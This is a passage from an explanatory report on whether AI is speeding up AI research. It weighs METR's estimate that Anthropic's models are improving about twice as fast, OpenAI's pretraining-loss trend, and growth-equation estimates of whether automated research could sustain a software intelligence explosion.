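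The same calculation can be applied to Anthropic's figures. If the 26% of work that Claude led in August had represented 26% of the staff's time and needed no supervision, the speed-up would have been about 1.35-fold (1/0.74). Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the true figure could be higher. The share of code that Claude writes is an even weaker guide to the speed-up. If programming took up 30% of researchers' time and Claude instantly did 90% of it, research would go about 1.4 times as fast.

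Anthropic's assessment that month was similar. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. At the time, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

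Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same kind of project. When code takes almost no work to write, researchers can choose projects that use more of it. They might test 20 versions of an idea instead of arguing over which one to try, or make a tool that would previously have taken too long to build. Thomas Kwa of METR uses economic reasoning to argue from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone give its individual researchers more than a twofold uplift. The company's research as a whole could still speed up by less, because researchers may spend the time they save waiting for experiments.

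In a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and the answers may partly reflect how unpleasant it would be for researchers who had come to depend on agents to work without them.

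Controlled experiments avoid relying on people's impressions. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

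This compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so Fable 5's full uplift over using no AI on this task is larger if Opus 4.6 also helped. But making a program run faster is among the easiest kinds of research to check, and the speed-up across a whole company could be much smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed this wider effect separately and estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate.

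## Has AI made AI progress faster?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. This estimate is the best evidence so far for the second premise, that AI speeds up AI progress. Benchmark scores support the doubling in pace fairly well, at least for tasks with clear answers. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and much of it is unpublished.

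### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal records on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

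The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR learned when each of these models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public ones. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test results.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have been surprising.

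According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this speed-up was bigger than METR had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

### What "twice as fast" measures

The benchmark part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the underlying method, item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks, so a model can get a score without taking every one. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

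Analysts can look for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a break and one after it, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. In METR's main analysis, the break came in October 2025 and the ratio was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scores for Anthropic's models rose about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 a year before it.

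The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger uncertainty comes from the scale itself, because ability has no natural unit like hours or dollars. Suppose one year's model solves 20 problems that its predecessor couldn't, and the next year's model solves another 20 that are harder. Whether progress sped up depends on how much harder the second 20 are, and to estimate that, the analyst has to assume how difficulty is distributed. Under different assumptions, METR's ratio ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

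The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 figure overstates the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the 1.4 figure is probably too low.

The doubling also applies only to tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. Anthropic's models could be improving more slowly at open-ended work such as choosing research questions, where they have done worst.

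### A jump, a late arrival or an acceleration

The scores of Anthropic's public models alone could have a simpler explanation, which is that they jumped once with the release of Mythos and otherwise kept to their old trend. A model as large as Mythos can raise scores once without making the next improvement come sooner. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the newest ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

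A mixture of a one-time jump and a lasting acceleration is still possible. A forum user replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the scores quite well. This would still be a substantial acceleration, but the lasting part would be smaller than METR's headline figure.

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to an improvement that OpenAI had already made. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability in 2024, apparently linked to the first reasoning models. AI agents could do little research at the time, so they can't have caused it. Commenting on METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the acceleration was mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of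 improvement roughly doubled too. On this view, each company sped up once, by about the same factor, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

This is a serious alternative explanation for the start of the acceleration, and METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in early 2025, well before the acceleration began, so this explanation works only if the company scaled up this kind of training many months later. Only unpublished data could show whether it did.

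A change in which company leads can also make the industry appear to speed up when no company has. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, their combined growth rate rose towards tenfold, even if neither company's own rate had changed. Trends that track a single company, such as METR's, avoid this problem.

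### Where the 80% comes from

METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is a judgement rather than a calculation. METR first confidently ruled out growth in Anthropic's training compute as the explanation, because that growth had been too slow to account for the change. It then weighed AI against other possible causes, such as hiring. It concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain.

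In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

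A twelvefold speed-up for individuals is compatible with a twofold speed-up for the company's models, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If each had supplied half of the growth in capability, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software efficiency would have to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

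Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on its old trend, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, because the pace grows with the square root of labour. Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times as much labour at the start and perhaps takes ten times as much by now, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

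This is close to the average in the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number, because people are poor judges of their own speed-up and Cotra's range is wide enough to fit many poll results.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

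Readers can see the AECI trend, and several have argued about how to fit it, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. The redactions also prevent readers from checking METR's analysis of several bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next year, where METR reported finding no significant obstacle.

The redacted evidence may not be decisive either. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR also said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much".

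### The part played by experimental compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic could also have used more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (November 28, 2026), Tadepalli argues that it probably did, and that AI therefore accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The argument uses a formula from Greenblatt:

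pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles what researchers get done and experimental compute stays on its old trend, software progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. A doubling is about the minimum that Kwa (2026) inferred from the growth in Anthropic's merged code.

But researchers who produce twice as many ideas can make good use of more chips to test them. Each additional chip is now worth more to the company, so it has a reason to buy more or move some over from other uses. If it also doubles experimental compute, the pace rises by another factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and so doubles overall (1.46 × 1.37 = 2).

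Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their exponents, which gives 55% to labour and 45% to compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR credited to AI. AI's direct contribution falls to 44% of the acceleration, experimental compute accounts for 36%, and other causes still account for the remaining 20%.

The split depends on how much experimental compute Anthropic actually added. The formula allows many combinations that double the pace of software progress:

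| Labour, compared with the old trend | Experimental compute, compared with the old trend | Labour's share of the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Unchanged | 100% |
| 2.7 times | 1.4 times | 80% |
| 2 times | 2 times | 55% |
| Unchanged | 4.7 times | 0% |

Tadepalli infers the additional compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the inference could be wrong. The obvious objection is that chips get harder to obtain as a company wants more of them, since it has to outbid others or take chips from training and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli answers that labour's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic would then have increased its compute by less than a third of the amount that would have been best at constant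 cost. Tadepalli thinks this unlikely for a company that presumably allocates its chips carefully.

Such a steep rise in cost isn't absurd when AI companies are competing for scarce chips. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and most of it goes to research and development. But fast growth alone doesn't help Tadepalli's case, because the formula requires experimental compute to have grown faster than it did before October 2025. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing figures for its experimental compute over time.

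Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the additional chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is in a sense responsible for the whole effect. This is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but a poor way to predict a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips is fixed by definition and a company can add experimental compute only by taking it from other uses.

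AI has made a large difference by either estimate. If the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI directly sped it up about 1.7-fold using METR's share of 80% (2^0.8), or about 1.4-fold using Tadepalli's 44% (2^0.44). Both figures support the second premise, but later models would have to contribute much more if the lower one is right.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the speed-up has reached a factor of two also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra describes two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute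 or other inputs.

In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but with less confidence than before. According to Benzinga, Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured improvement.

METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than Anthropic's "less than two".

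METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since moved closer to that view, writing in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already met it.

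The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure with these methods, since even METR's main analysis has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The choice of baseline matters more. METR compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic went through a slow stretch before late 2025, METR's ratio would overstate how close the company is to its threshold. Tadepalli attributes over a third of the acceleration to compute, which bears on the second condition.

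In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the report overlooked the risk that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it fully. It also found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion about those models, but mostly because of other evidence that they weren't capable enough.

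### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a longer series for a different measure, pretraining loss, covering 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. It measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training.

OpenAI expressed this loss as log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

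The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence that AI speeds up research than METR's twofold figure for Anthropic. OpenAI had struggled for about two years to scale up its pretraining. A LessWrong user points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The user suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, released the accumulated work of human researchers, and then used computing power that it could not use well before.

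A simple example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a company's research advances by one unit every year. For two years the company puts the gains into new models, and for the next two it puts in none. Over the following nine months it adds the two missing units along with the 0.75 from current research. Its models improve by half a unit a year over the first four years and by about 3.7 units a year after that. The measured pace rises more than sevenfold even though the research never speeds up.

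The actual backlog was surely less tidy, and AI may have helped OpenAI clear it. But a backlog can only be cleared once, so this explanation will become much less convincing if the loss continues to fall at the new rate through 2027.

The loss data also conflict with measures of finished models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index and another index, MCI, show no such break for OpenAI. In a research note of December 5, METR staff suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. For instance, a model could predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from long reasoning, which would keep its final scores on the old trend. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

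Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning, so a sevenfold change in how fast it falls is not a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

### Discoveries and long-run trends

Benchmarks and loss measure the models, but researchers can also look at what people and AI discover. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR published *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, which used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of new findings.

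Such records avoid some of the problems with AECI. New software vulnerabilities and faster algorithms are real results that others can check, and companies can't tune their models to them the way they can to a test. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and how much computing power they use, and it is only indirectly connected to the feedback loop. Finding vulnerabilities ten times as fast doesn't help anyone train a better model, whereas a few better training algorithms might. The study also appeared too early to cover the autumn of 2026.

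Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concluded that the available trends showed no signs of acceleration. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects it to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies. But new ideas get harder to find, and companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. They may therefore need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

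"Faster" can mean faster than before or faster than progress would be without AI. Suppose harder remaining ideas would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools double what researchers achieve. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. A steady trend is therefore compatible with AI making a large contribution, but it counts against an explosion, which requires progress to speed up.

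Naam published the essay on September 27, 2026, before the November reports. Naam did not have METR's assessment, which includes the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, or OpenAI's loss figures. METR's latest time horizons and OpenAI's October success rates also came later. Naam had data only on public models, so it was reasonable to see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change.

Anthropic's internal scores have since weakened the claim that AI progress hasn't accelerated at all. They don't contradict the narrower claim that nobody has observed runaway acceleration, since that would require the pace to keep rising rather than double once and hold steady. Naam's calculation that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself is a separate argument.

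### One doubling or a rising pace

The third premise requires progress to keep accelerating, and a doubling over one year can't establish that. The table shows three ways progress could continue after the pace has doubled. Each entry is that year's progress, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

| What happens after the pace doubles | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
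| It falls back to the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| It stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| It doubles again every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 |

All three look the same after one year, and only about a year has passed since the break in Anthropic's trend. METR's method doesn't distinguish them, because it fits a straight line to the period after the break and so assumes a constant pace. Extrapolations that reach superintelligence within a year or so assume something like the bottom row.

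Even if progress stayed at double its old pace without accelerating further, that would be evidence about the feedback loop. Suppose research effort had to grow threefold a year to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find. At twice the pace, researchers would run through the easier ideas in half the time, so effort would have to grow about ninefold a year to maintain it. Hiring can't sustain that growth for long. Cotra argues on similar grounds that AI's uplift would have to keep growing just to keep capabilities improving at the new rate. A one-time improvement in tools would raise the pace only temporarily.

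In *Updates from METR report*, an analysis for Forethought, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as moderate evidence that the loop could sustain an acceleration, but remains unsure whether it would. The doubling counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, on which additional research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. It doesn't test the more plausible view that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The evidence for the loop would also be weaker if hiring or growth in experimental compute had sped up significantly, and Tadepalli suspects the latter did.

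Another year of scores should help distinguish these possibilities. If Anthropic's best model gains about 29 AECI points between October 2026 and October 2027, the doubled pace will have held. A gain of about 15 points would mean a return to the old pace, and a gain of about 58 would mean the current pace had doubled again.

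## Would the feedback loop outrun diminishing returns?

A better AI system can do more research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The third premise is that the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty, so that progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. The loop is probably too weak for this today, while people still do much of the important research. It is much less clear whether it would be strong enough once AI did all the research, because some published estimates suggest it would be and others suggest it wouldn't.

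### The growth equation

Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli both start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research turns into better technology:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. Here it means software efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
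- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research effort adds up. At λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it brings only 1.4 times the progress, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

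Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to R^λ / A^β. If research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and they can't make those again.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

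More intuitively, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. At r = 1.2, doubling that input makes software 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2). The company can then run 2.3 times as many researchers, which is more than it needs for the next doubling. At r = 0.8, it can run only 1.7 times as many, which is too few, so progress slows.

The table assumes λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^−(1−1/r) times as long as the one before.

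| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 100% | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | about 10 days | 1.7 years |

If researchers duplicate more of each other's work, progress accelerates less for the same r. At λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 94% as long as the one before for r = 1.2, and 85% as long for r = 1.9.

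Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if r = 1.2 and after 21 months if r = 1.9. Forethought's essay on dynamics argues that this kind of growth is harder to reach than such models suggest. For example, the ten-day doubling time in the table is far shorter than the three months it takes to train a leading model.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast the process starts. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect companies to have far more automated researchers than leading human ones soon after AI can do all the research. The pace would then jump, whatever r is. If r were 0.8 and the first doubling took one month, software efficiency would still rise 32-fold in about seven months. The same gain takes more than three years if efficiency triples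 annually. Measured by calendar time, that would be an intelligence explosion, even though each doubling took longer than the last. If the process started slowly, an r slightly above 1 could take years to produce anything dramatic.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if efficiency has been growing steadily, because steady growth implies that the added input just offset the growing difficulty. If efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year while research input doubles once, r is 1.5.

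Forethought collected measurements of how quickly efficiency doubles in different fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems and about every eight months for language models. For a system that plays the video game Dota, the doubling time was 25 days, although that figure covers a short period. Close to half of the types of algorithms outside AI had hardly improved in decades. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models and settled on a doubling time of about six months. This falls between the eight months for training and the roughly four months it took for the cost of running a model to halve, though that cost also fell because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

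Tadepalli compares such estimates from several sources, including work by Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1 to 4 | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, compared with growth in the number of researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
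| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models, with published papers as the measure of research |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision, with published papers as the measure of research |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models, compared with staff growth at AI companies |

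The language-model estimate of 1.89 comes from the most relevant field, and its whole range lies above 1. But counting papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields and research that companies never publish. Only the chess estimate has a central value below 1, and it comes from programs that have little in common with today's AI.

Estimates of r can depend more on how research input is measured than on which field is studied. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year, which would give an r of 4.4. If experimental compute also counts as an input, r falls to 0.8. AI companies also draw on outside research, so neither their staff nor the whole sector's is clearly the right measure.

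### Algorithms that need more training compute

The measured growth in efficiency may also overstate the gains possible with a fixed stock of chips, because some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example based on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one four times as efficient. If a company discovers it and then scales up its training runs, the company will measure a fourfold gain, but with a fixed stock of chips it would have got only the 1.1-fold gain.

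This could greatly reduce r. Tadepalli cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that would have helped at any scale contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. If only the changes that help at any scale counted, r would be about 0.1.

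Davidson thinks the true bias is small, because AI companies probably compare models built only a few months apart, and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company uses three times as much training compute as it did a year earlier and measures a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. If it had used the new algorithms with the old amount of compute, it would have measured a 2.5-fold gain.

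That correction lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.9 would fall to about 1.4, still comfortably above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below it. Davidson's reassurance also applies mainly to companies' internal measurements, but several of the published estimates rely on data from a decade in which training compute grew enormously.

The bias may partly correct itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found algorithms suited to large training runs because their runs kept growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do.

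### How strong is the loop today?

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the present mixture of people and AI could sustain an acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

1. How much software efficiency rises with research effort. This is r, and they set it to 1 because efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year.
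2. How much AI capability rises with software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. How much research effort rises with AI capability.

The product must exceed 1. With their values for the first two factors, each additional index point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

By one estimate, each additional point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, but in a later survey Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

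The 9% is closer to an upper limit than a measurement. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and the calculation treats it as a fourfold increase in all research effort. Research also depends on compute, which doesn't become more plentiful when people work faster. By one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up only about a third of the cost of training models. The table shows the results when labour counts for only part of research effort.

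| Uplift to researchers over the 16 points | Weight of labour in research effort | Gain in research effort per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 100% | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Fourfold | 55%, as in Greenblatt's formula | 5% | 3.2 times |
| Fourfold | One third | 3% | 5.3 times |
| Twofold | One third | 1.5% | 11 times |

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The last two rows give almost the same range, so this conclusion is reasonable if labour has a small weight. The twofold uplift is also plausible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. Naam acknowledges that the conclusion could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

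Inference spending can be used to check this without relying on staff's estimates of their own productivity. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers should roughly match their weight in its research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from an older study of training and inference compute, that one more index point is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies of the model.

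In July 2026, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute. If that was also AI's weight in the research, each index point raised research effort by about 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be roughly four to nine times stronger to outrun diminishing returns. This is only a rough check, because the 12% may include experiments that agents ran and leaves out salaries. But it suggests the loop is weaker than the 9% figure implies.

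The loop would get stronger as AI's weight in research rose, and by these estimates it would reach the threshold when that weight was somewhere between half and nearly all of the total. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This can't continue for long, since a share can't exceed 100%, but the loop could become much stronger before the growth stops.

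The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest index points probably added more than the first ones. If the first eight points raised research effort 1.25-fold and the next eight raised it 3.2-fold, the total increase would still be fourfold. But the recent gain would be almost 16% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

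The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, each index point would have to raise research effort by only about 8%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. If r is 0.8, each point would have to raise research effort by 19%.

### Efficiency and capability

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a much better one.

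Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI can already handle, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less compute for its own tasks, but people still have to finish the rest, which holds up the research. If only capability improves, the same number of automated researchers must cover more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, with a return above 1 for each.

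Inference efficiency is the relevant kind because it determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. More efficient training can help a company build a better model but doesn't directly increase that number. Most earlier estimates of r used training efficiency, which companies and researchers have measured for longer.

Direct evidence on inference efficiency is limited, so Tadepalli combines it with three estimates from training. Dividing each by the growth in staff shows how much the result depends on the evidence chosen.

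| Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Weight | Efficiency return from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

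The weighted average efficiency return is 1.07, just above the threshold. Without the last row, it would be about 1.26, so much of the doubt about whether efficiency is improving fast enough comes from algorithms that depend on scale.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. They doubled about every 131 days after 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to training compute. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how much human work remains in tasks longer than the horizon, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of that remaining work.

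The effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily progress on one task can make up for slow progress on another. If the elasticity is zero, it can't, and Amdahl's law sets the limit. If people still have to do 20% of the work, research can go at most five times as fast, however cheap AI becomes. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 60 times.

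With these values, the capability return is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research input cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of 2.5, which raises the limit on research effort about 11-fold.

That apparently wide margin rests on little data. Only 15 of the tasks with measured human times took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. The capability return would fall to about 1.4 if either the long tasks followed Tadepalli's least favourable pattern or substitution were impossible, and to about 0.5 if both were true.

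Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough, with returns above 1, in 49% of them. Only capability did in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, which could hold back progress even if both returns were high. On the other hand, it counts research judgement better than any human's only as greater efficiency at tasks people can already do, and such judgement might be worth much more than this.

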